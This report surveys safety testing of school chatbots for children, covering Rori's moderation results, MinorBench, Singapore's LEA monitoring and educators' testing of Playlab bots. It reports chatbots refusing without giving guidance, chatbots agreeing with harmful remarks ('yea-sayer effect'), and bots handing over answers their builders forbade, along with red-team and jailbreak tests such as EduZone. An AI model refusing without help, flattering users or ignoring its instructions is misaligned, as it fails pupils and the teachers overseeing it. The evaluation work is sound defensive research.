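Public use revealed problems the earlier stages had missed. Students sent 54,384 messages, and 0.31% of them scored at least 0.1 in some category, mostly for harassment or sexual content. The filter flagged messages in 27 conversations, and the researchers agreed that every flagged message deserved a correction. The only high-risk alert was a mistake, because the student had used violent language that called for a corrective reply but showed no sign of self-harm.

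The researchers looked at 48 conversations in which a student's message had scored at least 0.1 without being flagged. In 40 of them, the student had written something that called for caution or correction. GPT-3.5 responded well in 37 of those 40 and ignored the remark or hedged in the other three. The team uses the term "yea-sayer effect" for cases where a chatbot endorses, or fails to object to, something harmful that the user has written. The red-teamers had found nothing obviously wrong after the final changes to the prompt, and students in the classroom test wrote little that GPT-3.5 needed to object to.

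These counts also show how much the filter relied on the model. The filter caught 27 (40%) of the 67 conversations known to contain a student message that needed a response. GPT-3.5 handled most of the rest without help. If a team replaced GPT-3.5 with a model more inclined to agree, the product could be much less safe even with the same filter.

### More trouble from students than from the model

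Students sent inappropriate messages more often than GPT-3.5 did. At least 67 conversations, about one in 130, included a student message that needed correcting, while the researchers found a poor reply in three conversations. No GPT-3.5 message scored above 0.044, and staff who reviewed the model's messages judged none objectionable.

The direction of this result is convincing, but the moderation tool exaggerates the gap because it detects harmful text, and a reply that simply agrees with the student may contain nothing worse than "good point". An OpenAI moderation tool also missed most of the successful attacks that Wan and colleagues had labelled by hand. In Rori's case, people found the three poor replies only because they read conversations in which the student's message had a raised score. The sample was also small. With three poor replies out of 40, GPT-3.5's true failure rate in such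 conversations could be from about 2% to 20%.

Rori guided the chat by asking questions about learning, and students sent about six messages per conversation on average. Levonian and colleagues acknowledge that this structure may also have prevented the kinds of message that would lead to a bad reply. A homework helper that lets pupils raise any subject would give the model many more chances to reply badly.

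Even so, the result changes what a school needs to test. Most of the tests described so far start with a risky message and score the reply for harm. When a twelve-year-old swears at a maths tutor, harm is seldom the main concern. The tutor could ignore the swearing, ask the student to stop or ask them to rephrase, and each choice teaches the student something different about how to behave. Teachers make these choices every day, so the researchers treat the problem partly as classroom management. Students in Singapore also test boundaries with chatbots, according to Yeo's *LLM Safety in an Educational Context*.

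Honest questions are harder to handle. Levonian and Henkel give the example of a student who asks whether it is okay to get pregnant before marriage. A chatbot could say that it depends, ignore the question or explain that it can't discuss the subject. Parents in Freetown and Kigali may disagree about which response is right, as may parents at the same school. If a filter treated the question as sexual content, the chatbot would tell the student off for asking. The researchers suggest learning more about students' cultural backgrounds so that corrections fit local expectations, but they did not try this.

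### Acting on a disclosure

Most school systems require teachers to report certain disclosures, such as abuse, to school leaders, mental health professionals or the police. Rori's team wrote a basic protocol for reporting sexual abuse or suicidal thoughts but had never needed it by the time of the 2025 paper. The researchers say their work therefore can't show how best to respond to a disclosure or a threat of violence.

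The lack of disclosures offers only limited reassurance. At the weekly rate that OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT users, about 12 of Rori's 8,168 students would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The comparison is rough, because few people would bring up suicide in a ten-turn chat about learning maths. But the moderation tool could also have missed an indirect disclosure. A child's message saying they don't want to go home contains no violent or sexual words, so it might score close to zero.

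The project's dashboard would not reliably have caught such a message either. *Monitoring student safety during generative chats* (2024), a blog post by one of the researchers, explains that staff reviewed every message above the threshold to decide whether someone should follow up in person. They also saw the three messages just above the threshold and the three just below, which helped them judge whether the filter was too strict or too lax. This is a quick and sensible check on borderline messages, but it can't reveal a serious message with a very low score. Reading a random sample of low-scoring conversations, as the researchers did after the classroom test, is a better way to look for such messages.

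When the filter did find a high-risk message, Rori stopped replying until a person had reviewed the chat. Levonian and colleagues argue that this handover is more ethical than having a model improvise a reply to a child in danger. The argument is strong if the person responds quickly. But if the email comes on a Friday night, a child who has just disclosed something serious may be left waiting, and the message they received named no helpline or other adult. The researchers agree that ending the conversation is not ideal, and propose starting a live chat with a person or connecting the student to someone at their school. The second option would have been difficult in the public release, because those students were not using Rori through a school.

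Shared devices make it even harder to find the right child. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google and the education organisation Fab AI on a trial in Sierra Leone, describes students working in pairs on tablets that other pairs used in later lessons. The researchers also removed personal details from the transcripts before analysing them. This protects students' privacy, but a researcher who found a disclosure could not tell from the transcript who had written it. A school that intends to act on alerts needs a separate, secure record of who was using each device.

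That trial had an advantage over Rori's public release because a teacher was in the room. Students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, 97.4% of them in conversations that another Gemini model classified, each as a whole, as on topic. This figure is not a safety score, because a long exchange about fractions could have counted as on topic even if it contained one worrying sentence.

A stricter approach is to have a person approve every message before the student sees it. Eedi, a maths-learning company, tried this with 165 students, using 17 tutors to check replies drafted by an AI system. A full audit of the drafts found no harmful content, and the tutors approved 82.3% of them with little or no editing. This approach gives a student in distress immediate access to an adult, but it would be expensive for thousands of students using WhatsApp at home.

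### After GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and Rori no longer depends on it. According to Anthropic's *Rising Academies’ chatbot tutors reach 150,000+ students across Sub-Saharan Africa with Claude*, Rori uses Claude and has students in Ghana, Sierra Leone, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda. The three poor replies out of 40 don't show how Claude would have answered the same students. A newer model might object more reliably to abusive remarks, or it might lecture children who only swore at a difficult sum.

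The order of testing is still worth copying. Adults who know the students send the worst messages first, when no child can see the reply. A supervised class then shows whether the safeguards get in the way of ordinary use, and a public release with close monitoring reveals messages that neither group thought to write. Fixed replies to the most serious messages still work if the model changes, since the model doesn't write them. The thresholds need more attention. OpenAI warns that updates to its moderation tool can change the scores, so a threshold that worked in spring may be too high by autumn. Rori's team used its dashboard to adjust the thresholds.

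The safety results also don't cover the open-ended service for maths questions. This service finds the most relevant section of a prealgebra textbook and gives it to GPT-3.5 along with the student's question. Nine educators and designers ranked its answers to 51 real questions from another maths platform. They tended to prefer the answers GPT-3.5 gave when it could use the textbook if relevant to those it gave when it had to use it. All the questions were about maths, so the rankings didn't test how the service would respond if a student asked about something else. The team planned to introduce the service with the same monitoring as the chat.

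Later work on Rori has focused on learning. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* proposes a large randomised trial in Ghana. Levonian and colleagues had urged researchers to look for subtler harms than abuse, and *SafeTutors* (2026) tests for several that affect how students learn. On one of its measures, harm to students' ability to monitor their own thinking, GPT-5-mini failed in 66 to 73% of single replies, depending on the subject. A moderation tool built to detect hate, sex and violence would be unlikely to flag any of these failures.

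### FlexEval

After Rori switched from GPT-3.5 to Claude, its developers could no longer rely on the old results. FlexEval, a free testing tool from the Digital Harbor Foundation, where Levonian also worked, makes it easier to test again. Christie, Moreau-Pernet and colleagues describe two uses in *FlexEval*. Developers can collect conversations that went wrong, feed the opening messages to a new version of their chatbot and score its replies. They can also score finished conversations from a chatbot already in use, and withdraw a version that behaves badly.

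Developers can score each message with a short program, such as one that measures length or reading level, or have a language model apply a written rubric. FlexEval's rubrics include one for the yea-sayer effect, which grades replies from A to F. Rori's team could use it on the 40 conversations in which a student needed correcting, to see whether Claude does better than GPT-3.5's 37. A good result would show that Claude handles those students' messages well, but the team would need to add new conversations to the test set as students wrote other things.

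In a demonstration, Christie and colleagues gave several models the openings of conversations in which people had provoked older chatbots into harmful replies. They scored the new replies with OpenAI's moderation tool and had GPT-4 apply the yea-sayer rubric to them. They present this as an illustration rather than a finding and advise developers to check any rubric against human judgment before relying on it.

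FlexEval runs on the user's own computer, and no data leave it unless the user asks an outside service to generate or grade replies. This matters when the conversations involve children. A school that used GPT-4 to grade replies would send pupils' messages to OpenAI. A model running on the school's own computer would avoid this but might grade less accurately.

FlexEval is still in development. PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists a release on 21 May 2026. Digital Harbor Foundation's *Motivation*, part of the documentation, explains that the tool no longer depends on the OpenAI software that its developers first built it on. Users still have to run it from Python or a command line, so a school counsellor could write the rubric but would probably need a developer to run the test.

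## Singapore's tests and chat logs from a national learning platform

FlexEval's developers suggest building tests from conversations that went wrong. Researchers at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, did something similar for children. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) describes how they read pupils' messages to classroom chatbots and wrote a public set of test prompts. In a separate study, Yeo used some of their ideas about risk and had teachers label real conversations from the Student Learning Space, an online platform that, according to GovTech's *AI in Education*, is open to every teacher and student in the national school system.

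### How pupils' messages became test prompts

Khoo and colleagues began by interviewing two primary school teachers who had tried a chatbot in science lessons. One said that pupils felt safe with it and asked it things they might never ask an adult. The same teacher said that inappropriate questions were far more common when pupils worked alone than in groups, where classmates would alert the teacher. The other had noticed that pranksters soon got bored. Both thought it impractical to check every pupil's chat by hand.

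The researchers then read two sets of logs, one with 282 messages from a science class and the other with 26,525 from a general teaching chatbot that several teachers used. The logs had no student IDs, so the number of pupils is unknown. Many messages were about sex. Others were about illegal acts, and pupils often asked for a legal way to do them. Pupils also swore at the chatbot and tried racist slurs on it. One child wrote that their mum had called them a mistake, and asked whether it was true.

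Khoo and colleagues combined these findings with existing work on children's online safety and chose six categories: danger, sexual content, profanities, hate, self-harm and substance use. The researchers say these categories are ordinary, but the questions within them are unusual. For example, a child is more likely to ask what a swear word means than to request a page of obscenities. The researchers wrote 299 prompts by hand, about 50 per category, adapting real messages where they could. Some prompts describe situations an adult would be unlikely to think of, such as tying a skateboard to a dog.

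### Four system prompts

Khoo and colleagues sent all 299 prompts to six models under four system prompts. The first called the model a teaching assistant for children. The second made it a maths tutor that guides 12-year-olds step by step. The third added an instruction not to answer anything irrelevant, and the fourth also asked for responses safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old. The table shows the share of prompts refused.

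| Model | Teaching assistant | Maths tutor | Maths tutor, nothing irrelevant | Same, plus safe for age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.3% | 56.2% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.4% | 28.8% | 76.6% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 70.6% | 96.3% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.4% | 65.9% | 87.3% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.4% | 31.4% | 92.6% | 71.6% |
| R1 Distilled | 6.4% | 17.1% | 22.4% | 19.1% |

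Every model refused most often with the third prompt, although the sentence that prompt added is about relevance, not safety. MinorBench has no harmless questions, so a tutor that answered only arithmetic questions would score 100%.

Adding the sentence about safety then made every model refuse less, probably because it invites a careful answer, which the test does not reward. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted replies into refusals and answers, and the researchers treated every answer as unsafe. One prompt asks whether microwaving a phone will recharge it. The best reply is a firm no with a warning about fire, but that could count as an answer and therefore as a failure. In an example from the judge's instructions, a user asks what to do about feeling sad, and the chatbot says it can't answer and suggests a therapist. This counts as a refusal and therefore as a success. The fourth prompt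 may well have produced better replies than the third, but refusal rates don't measure reply quality.

Khoo and colleagues attribute the second prompt's improvement over the first mainly to its mention of the child's age. But the second prompt also narrowed the job to maths, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The results show that a system prompt can work on one model and fail on a closely related one. R1 Distilled is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with further training in reasoning. Under the third prompt, Llama refused 92.6% of the requests and R1 Distilled refused 22.4%. All six models date from early 2025 or earlier, so their ranking doesn't show which model a school should buy now.

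### Later tests for children and teenagers

*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) compared two safeguards in a newer run of MinorBench. The classifier Llama Guard 3 let through 291 of the 299 prompts, which is good evidence that general filters miss innocently worded questions from children. The researchers' own detector, GAUGE, which uses the model's word probabilities to track the emotional direction of a reply, let through only 18, but this figure doesn't measure false alarms. On a separate collection of dialogues, GAUGE scored a random harmful dialogue higher than a random safe one only about 67% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.

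Several successors look at the quality of the reply. *EduGuardBench* (2025) distinguishes a refusal that explains why something is wrong from one that only cites the rules. *EGS* (2026) describes a safety layer for educational chatbots that is designed to give the first kind. On EduGuardBench's harmful prompts, the layer cut the share of replies that did not refuse from 34.67% to 2.13%. Under a stricter judge, which looked for leaked harmful content, the share with no clear refusal fell from 67.33% to 36.13%. It is evidently hard to teach a pupil about a danger without describing it.

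Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested 13 models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Their judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including suitable language, emotional support and sensible limits. They asked each question with no sign of the user's age, with hints that the user was a child, and with the age range stated in the system prompt. Compared with no sign of age, hints raised the average score by 0.89 points and stating the age range raised it by 1.67. This is better evidence for the effect of age than MinorBench's, because the chatbot's job stayed the same. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports a similar result from another benchmark, KORA, where scores rose by an average of 26 points when models were given the child's age. A school chatbot's system prompt should therefore state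 the pupils' ages.

Arif and colleagues also found that models often refused without giving adequate guidance, a fault that MinorBench rewards. When the models had no sign of the user's age, they did this in 83.8% of replies about self-harm. In a smaller check, the researchers read 65 replies to children whose parent or relative might be hurting them. About a quarter simply recommended a parent or relative, and only 30.8% explicitly suggested an adult outside the situation. A rubric that requires only "a trusted adult" would pass both kinds of reply.

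Tests for older students have grown too. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models with 1,283 prompts written for three age bands up to 18. Scores for interactivity tended to fall as scores for age-appropriateness rose. *EduZone* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with requests that hid a harmful aim inside ordinary schoolwork. The models complied with 29.9% of single messages. When a simulated user adapted to the replies over up to five turns, they complied at least once in 53.6% of conversations. Some of that increase would come from the extra turns even without the adaptation.

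### Twelve educators and 120 conversations

Yeo worked with real conversations between students and the Learning Assistant (LEA), the platform's chatbot for students in Primary 4 (about age ten) and above. LEA asks questions instead of giving direct answers. Teachers decide when to switch it on and how many messages each student may send. They can also read the conversation logs, according to the Ministry of Education's page *Learning Assistant*.

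The conversations came from five weeks of online and blended lessons. The team used these logs and published research, including MinorBench, to draft eight categories: toxic, hateful, violent, sexual, self-harm, cyberbullying, cognitive shortcuts and age-inappropriate behaviour. It then picked 120 conversations that showed risky behaviour but were hard to judge. Twelve educators, chosen for their knowledge of teaching or student wellbeing, decided whether each conversation needed a teacher to step in and which categories applied. Each educator also explained their reasoning in a one-hour interview.

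Much of what worried the educators would pass an ordinary safety filter. Students often told LEA to do the task for them, or typed nonsense and irrelevant questions to avoid working. They also commonly used demeaning and threatening language towards the chatbot, perhaps because it can't retaliate and the chat feels private. Some students described upsetting events that were less serious than self-harm but still needed an adult's attention, while others made up shocking stories for fun. The educators wanted a system that could tell the real accounts from the invented ones.

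The revised list added student distress, emotional overreliance on AI and use of AI as a distraction. Yeo also presents cognitive shortcuts and age-inappropriate behaviour as new. They are new compared with general safety frameworks, but both were already in the team's draft.

Newer tests support the focus on shortcuts. In experiments by Park, Han and colleagues, attempts to get help with cheating, plagiarism or invented data succeeded 80.3% of the time, the highest rate of any category. The models almost never refused outright. The models in KORA's tests scored only 16% on academic dishonesty and 14% on cognitive atrophy, its term for letting a chatbot do one's thinking.

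Categories written for schools can also improve a filter. On a sample of 260 scenarios, Park, Han and colleagues found that models with the ShieldGemma classifier in front of them still gave risky help 35.6% of the time. Giving ShieldGemma the researchers' list of educational risks cut this to 11.7%. Telling a model that it was an educational assistant reduced risky help only from 41.8% to 37.9%. However, the list given to ShieldGemma also defined the test, and the researchers did not report how many legitimate requests the filter blocked.

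Yeo gives no figures for how much the 12 educators agreed. They would probably agree less on 120 conversations chosen for being unclear than on a normal week's chats, but the figures would show how consistent an automatic system could realistically be. A sample selected this way also cannot show how common any behaviour is.

### Accuracy before speed

The team has built a first version of a system that uses a language model to read every conversation with LEA and flag the risky ones for teachers. It was being piloted when Yeo wrote, and there were no accuracy figures yet.

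The educators wanted this system to put accuracy before speed. Teachers who keep opening alerts that turn out to be jokes may stop checking them, so false alarms can lead to missed cases even when the software flags them correctly. The design therefore shows teachers the whole conversation rather than a single alarming line. Urgent matters, especially self-harm, would still trigger a quick alert.

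Suppose a ten-year-old answering questions about pond life types that dad threw a chair again, adds "lol", and goes back to the questions. A system that is cautious about sending alerts may take the "lol" and the return to work as signs of mischief. If its designers require stronger evidence for an alert, the system will miss quiet messages like this one first, and those belong to the distress category that the educators had just added. Even a correct alert may arrive after the child has gone home. Yeo recognises that missed cases leave vulnerable students without support, but does not estimate how many the system would miss.

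The way LEA handles digressions makes such misses more serious. *Not all AI chatbots are the same*, an article in the ministry's magazine Schoolbag, says LEA always points students back to the task when they digress. That is sensible for a pupil who wants to talk about football, but the child with the chair would get another question about frogs, and any help would have to come from the teacher.

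Somebody still has to read better alerts, and Yeo doesn't resolve the extra work for teachers or the problem of students who stop writing honestly because they feel watched. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) recommends showing instructors a summary of each session by default, without the raw transcript. This conflicts with the educators' wish for full context, unless an alert opens the transcript. Summaries would work well for shortcuts and distraction. Teachers in *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) wanted to see who was behind or struggling, which is useful at the end of a lesson and seldom urgent.

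Parents have also started asking for results. In The Straits Times' *Schools guide students to use AI purposefully for learning* (2026), a ministry official listed LEA's safeguards, such as the cap on messages. In a reply to the newspaper, *How will we know if AI safeguards in schools work?* (2026), reader Daphne Anne Rodrigues wrote that these describe intentions, not outcomes, and asked about independent evaluation. Her letter was mainly about overreliance, but error rates from the monitoring pilot would address part of it.

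### What another country would have to rebuild

School policy seems to have shaped the Singaporean categories more than law has. The ministry's guidelines say that students should seek emotional support from trusted adults or helplines, not chatbots, so a student who confides in LEA every week is using it in a way the ministry discourages. A school elsewhere that had bought a wellbeing chatbot would regard the same chats as normal use. Shortcuts are a concern in many countries, but what counts as one depends on the product. Asking LEA for the answer goes against its design, while another tutor might offer worked solutions.

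Views about what children should be told also differ. MinorBench treats abortion and some aspects of sexual health as adult topics, and warns that even explaining a swear word to a child can be a problem. Arif and colleagues want a child who asks how babies are made to get a simple, supportive explanation. A model that refused to answer would pass MinorBench but do badly on Arif and colleagues' test. A country with early sex education would need to rewrite many of MinorBench's sexual prompts, or at least reverse their scoring.

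The legal parts are smaller. Age limits for alcohol and tobacco vary, as do the rules on what a teacher must report. Singapore's rules may also change. Berita Harian's *S’pura sedia ambil langkah berwaspada kawal ‘AI chatbot’ demi keselamatan kanak-kanak* (2026) reports that the government is closely watching chatbots as another online space where children need protection.

Language needs the most work. *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, by Hu, Hee and colleagues, includes a separate set of attacks in Singlish, the local form of English, and in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. GovTech's *Responsible AI Benchmark* includes harmful prompts with local wording for a physics tutor. Translating an English test can reveal a chatbot's weakness in another language, but it is not enough to show that the chatbot is safe in that language. When Arif and colleagues translated their questions, the models scored significantly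 lower in Urdu than in English, and the smaller models did particularly badly.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a full rebuild for China, with 715 single-turn items based on 143 situations from Chinese social life. The 13 models tested were all weak in situations where a teenager might meet someone offline. Neither MinorBench nor LEA's list has a separate category for this risk.

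Some of the material could be used unchanged in other countries, since putting a phone in a microwave is dangerous anywhere. The labelling exercise would also be easy to repeat, as it involved 12 educators, 120 conversations and a dozen hours of interviews. Getting the conversations may be harder. Singapore has one platform for all its schools, but a country where each district buys its own chatbot would have to negotiate with every vendor for the logs.

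## Teachers testing the chatbots they built

Singapore's chat logs show what pupils type, but the logs of a course run from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States also show how the people who built the chatbots had tested them. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 87 educators in higher education, the 214 chatbots they built, and 17,407 messages sent between February 2025 and July 2026. The educators had tried most of the ordinary ways people later used the chatbots, but only about a quarter of the adversarial ones.

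### The course and the labels

The online course taught educators to write system prompts and to evaluate a model's answers. One assignment was to build and test a chatbot on Playlab, a nonprofit platform that requires no programming. The builder describes in plain language how the bot should behave and can then share it through a link.

Builders could choose whether to share their bots, and they released 36 to their intended users, mostly college students, who held 902 conversations with them. The builders held another 713 conversations, and other people on the course held 125.

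Of the 214 system prompts, 27 were the course's unedited template. The other 187 all gave the bot a task, but only a third told it to withhold direct answers, and 1.6% mentioned confidentiality.

Two researchers independently labelled a random tenth of the material by hand, then settled their disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled everything using their definitions and examples. It marked each user message as desired, adversarial or other, and each bot message as a success, a failure or other. Adversarial messages also got a label for their aim: getting the answer, having the bot write the assignment, probing the bot's boundaries, jailbreaking it, or evading detection.

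One researcher checked a tenth of Claude's labels, with extra examples of rare labels and of labels that had changed when Claude repeated the task. For messages, the kappa between Claude and the researcher was 0.71, compared with 0.89 between the two people. A kappa of 0.71 is good enough for broad comparisons, but it covers user and bot messages together, and adversarial messages are rare, so a few wrong labels could noticeably change the results for them.

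### What builders tried and what users did

To compare builders with users, the researchers counted each combination of a bot and a kind of use as one pair. For example, if students ask a statistics tutoring bot to explain a concept, check their working and give them the answer to an assignment, that makes three pairs. A builder who tested the bot by asking for an explanation and a check, but never for the answer, covered the two ordinary pairs and missed the adversarial one.

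Builders had tested 91% of the ordinary pairs that later occurred, but only 6 of the 23 adversarial pairs (26%). Four of those six were boundary probes. The other two were requests for the answer, which users made to eight bots but builders had tried on only two of them. Builders had never tried ghostwriting, jailbreaks or evading detection on a bot where users later attempted them.

The true gap may be wider. Xiao and colleagues describe the builders' conversations as taking place before release, but *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on nearly the same data, found that only 60% of builders' conversations with released bots came before the first user's conversation. If the comparison includes any later ones, they would make the builders look better prepared than they were.

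When people used the bots, 75% of the replies followed the system prompts. Giving away the answer accounted for 38% of the failures with users, compared with 4% of the failures the builders had seen. Of the failures with users that gave away the answer, 92% came from bots instructed not to give direct answers.

The 92% figure shows that bots don't always follow the instruction, but it does not mean that the instruction fails 92% of the time. Handing over an answer is mainly a fault when the builder has forbidden it, so most such faults will come from bots with the instruction. A single bot may also account for much of the figure. By the labels in *EduWild*, bots gave the answer too early in about 77 of 900 conversations, and roughly 61 of those were with the same bot.

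*Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,479 conversations from a pilot in Washington state schools, between 878 pupils and bots that 16 teachers had configured. The bots gave final answers in 7.7% of conversations when the teacher had told them not to, and in 16.2% when the teacher had not. Teachers chose which bots got the instruction, so other differences between the lessons may have contributed. The rate was 26.1% when pupils asked outright for the answer and 12.5% otherwise.

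One of the 27 middle-school teachers in *Will It Teach as Intended?* told a chatbot not to give the answer and found that one model obeyed while another did not. The instruction seems to help, but it needs testing under pressure, and again whenever the model changes.

### More testing without fewer failures

Most builders tested their bots a little. The median builder held three test conversations, and 61% of the tested bots were tested on a single day, before release. The researchers sorted the bots by how thoroughly their builders had tested them.

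| Testing | What the builder did | Share of bots | Later used by other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative refinement | Tested and revised repeatedly | 14% | 53% |
| Limited evaluation | Ran a few purposeful checks | 29% | 46% |
| Opportunistic exploration | Chatted casually or inconsistently | 39% | 37% |
| No testing | Left little or no sign of testing | 19% | – |

Bots with more test conversations did not fail less often. Across the 36 released bots, the rank correlation between the amount of testing and the failure rate was 0.05 (p = 0.79), where zero means no relationship. Failure rates also did not differ reliably between the four levels of testing.

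This result is only weak evidence that testing is useless. With 36 bots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Half of the released bots had fewer than ten conversations with users, which makes their failure rates unreliable. Builders may also have done the most testing on bots that were giving them trouble.

Testing also can reduce failures only if the builder changes something afterwards. Playlab keeps no accessible history of edits to the system prompt, so the researchers could not easily tell who had fixed a fault and who had only noticed it. Xiao and colleagues' own explanation is that builders mostly tested the wrong situations.

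### Playing the cooperative student

Xiao and colleagues argue that experts who test their own bots naturally act like the cooperative students they have in mind when they teach. A lecturer who has built a statistics tutor will type a half-finished attempt, ask a sensible question and act on the hint. Because the lecturer knows what the bot is for and has no assignment to hand in, they may not think to demand the finished answer.

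This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the logs, and the small number of tests could alone account for much of the gap. If one student conversation in ten includes a request for the answer, a builder who behaved like the students would have only a 27% chance of making that request in three conversations. Ordinary uses are common enough to come up almost immediately in testing. Comparing how often builders and users sent adversarial messages would help separate the two explanations.

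Schoolteachers may be more suspicious testers than lecturers. Yoo, Jin and Kim (2025), in *How Do Teachers Create Pedagogical Chatbots?*, interviewed seven schoolteachers in Korea, four of whom had drawn on their classroom experience to test how their chatbots handled inappropriate messages. One tested her bot by posing as a motivated student and as an unmotivated one. But none of the seven tested systematically, and the interviewers stepped in when beginners skipped testing. One teacher was unsure how a bot should respond to swearing, and without a clear idea of the right response, even a well-chosen test is hard to judge.

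Teachers can imagine different kinds of students when a lesson calls for it. In *A Piece of Theatre* (2024), teachers designing chatbots for cyberbullying lessons wanted role-plays with several characters, so that students could see an incident from different perspectives.

Playing all these students by hand takes time, though. For *TeachTune*, Jin, Yoo and colleagues (2024) first interviewed five teachers, who typically exchanged about 15 turns with a science tutor bot to review it properly. One tested emotional questions because, she said, these take up most of students' conversations. The researchers then built a tool in which simulated students with different levels of knowledge and motivation talk to the bot while the teacher reads. In an experiment with 30 science teachers, those who had the tool checked a wider range of students with less effort. However, a simulated student who lacks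 motivation won't try to cheat unless someone includes that behavior.

Colleagues could also help test the bots. Some of the Korean teachers' colleagues review one another's bots, and people on the Carnegie Mellon course tried 63 bots that others had built. Xiao and colleagues compared only the builders' own tests with later use, so their results don't show whether a colleague would have tried the attacks the builders missed.

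### Writing tests from earlier logs

Xiao and colleagues propose that courses base their test categories on the adversarial messages users sent to earlier cohorts' bots. Teachers would collect these messages, sort them by aim, and have each new builder hold one test conversation per category. The current labels cover five aims, so each builder would hold five conversations. Another institution could apply the same method to its own logs and might get a different list.

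The researchers also want builders to record each repair, including the test message, the bad reply, the change to the prompt, and the new reply to the same message. The platform could store these versions and suggest tests from past failures. Builders would no longer have to imagine how a student might seek a shortcut, because they would have examples from the course.

However, one conversation per category is too few. If a bot gives the answer in 26% of conversations in which a student asks for it, as in the Washington pilot, a single test has a 26% chance of revealing the fault. Teachers would need about ten tests for a 95% chance.

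Xiao and colleagues have not yet tried the proposal on a new cohort, but *EduWild* reports a test of repairs based on the logs. Its researchers wrote extra instructions to prevent each of the six failures that appeared in more than 10% of conversations, including skipped steps, too many questions at once and breaches of the builder's restrictions. They recruited 200 college students to play the intended users of ten bots. The average number of these failures per conversation fell from 1.41 with the original bots to 0.49 with the extra instructions.

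Giving away the answer was not among the six faults because it appeared in only 8.6% of the logged conversations. In the experiment it rose from 6.0% to 9.8%, though with 100 students in each group, that increase could be due to chance. Still, choosing by frequency leaves out rare faults, however serious, and a repair aimed at common faults might make a rare one worse.

### What a study with pupils would need to measure

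The Carnegie Mellon results come from adults only, and from a small number of bots. According to *EduWild*, 15 educators built nearly all of the released bots, and five bots accounted for 56% of users' conversations. The course also had no test at the start, so it is unclear whether its graduates tested more carefully than they would have without it. A study of schoolteachers should have them build and test a bot before and after the training.

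The larger gap is that the labels had no category for messages from a student in distress, such as one who mentions in the middle of an assignment that they can't see the point of going on. The adversarial uses were mostly about cheating and boundaries, but this student isn't attacking the bot or using it as the builder planned. The comparison therefore could not show whether builders had prepared for such a message. Of the 29 kinds of failure in *EduWild*, the closest is a bot that carries on unchanged when a student signals confusion, frustration or lack of time.

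Better labels would not be enough, because only one or two of the 902 users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent if OpenAI's weekly estimate for ChatGPT applied to them. A school would also have to add test categories from people who work with children.

Disclosure of abuse is an obvious topic for teachers to test. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) draws on research showing that children often mention harm in passing, attribute it to a friend, or say it and then take it back. Egal and Taskin examined 17 sets of risk categories from filters, tests and policies, and found none with a category for a child disclosing harm by another person.

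Egal and Taskin sent six chatbots five invented messages in which children disclosed harm. None of the 30 replies contained the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child said a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret. They did much worse when a child mentioned their own injury while asking for help with homework. The sample is small, but a teacher could run a similar test in an afternoon.

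A study with pupils would therefore need to record whether builders had tested the bot with a disclosure of harm made in passing, separately from whether they had tested it with attempts to cheat. It would also need more detailed labels for the bot's replies than success and failure. Park and colleagues distinguish a refusal, a safe answer, a risky answer with safety guidance and a risky answer without it. For disclosures, the labels should also cover whether the bot recognised the disclosure, asked an open question, and named an adult who was not the source of the harm.

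Researchers should also check whether a chatbot still responds well when the user argues with its first reply. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. When the teenager pushed back, the rate of failures to keep to limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, unless the system prompt took the user's age into account. A builder who tests a disclosure and stops after one kind reply would miss this increase.

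Finally, the study would have to record whether an adult saw the conversation, how soon, and what they did. This is impossible with Playlab's anonymous links, because the researchers could not even tell whether two conversations came from the same person.

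## Using red-team tests to watch a school chatbot in service

A school that gives every pupil an account can trace a worrying conversation to a child and send an adult to help. Playlab's anonymous links made this impossible. The school's testers can also re-run the fixed red-team tests on the live product, apply the same rubric to pupils' real conversations, and turn the failures they find into new tests.

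### What each use can detect

| Use | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running fixed tests on a schedule and after every model change | A fault that came with a new model, system prompt or filter | Situations that nobody wrote a test for, or a pupil who needs help today |
| Applying the rubric to real conversations | Bad replies to real pupils, and roughly how common they are | Bad replies that the judge misses, or harm that leaves no trace in the text |
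| Turning live failures into new tests | The return of a known fault, and whether a repair works | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |

Re-running the tests requires few resources and no pupil data. Suppose the firm behind the homework helper has 300 test scenarios and the current version fails six. If a new model fails 18 under the same judge, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it fails ten, chance could easily account for the rise, and the testers would learn more from reading the new failures than from comparing totals.

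Software engineers call this regression testing. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) list it as a defence against updates that weaken a model's safeguards. They also list the lack of a rollback as a weakness of deployed systems, so a supplier should keep the previous version ready to restore. The tests should also run on a schedule, because suppliers may change a model or filter without telling the school.

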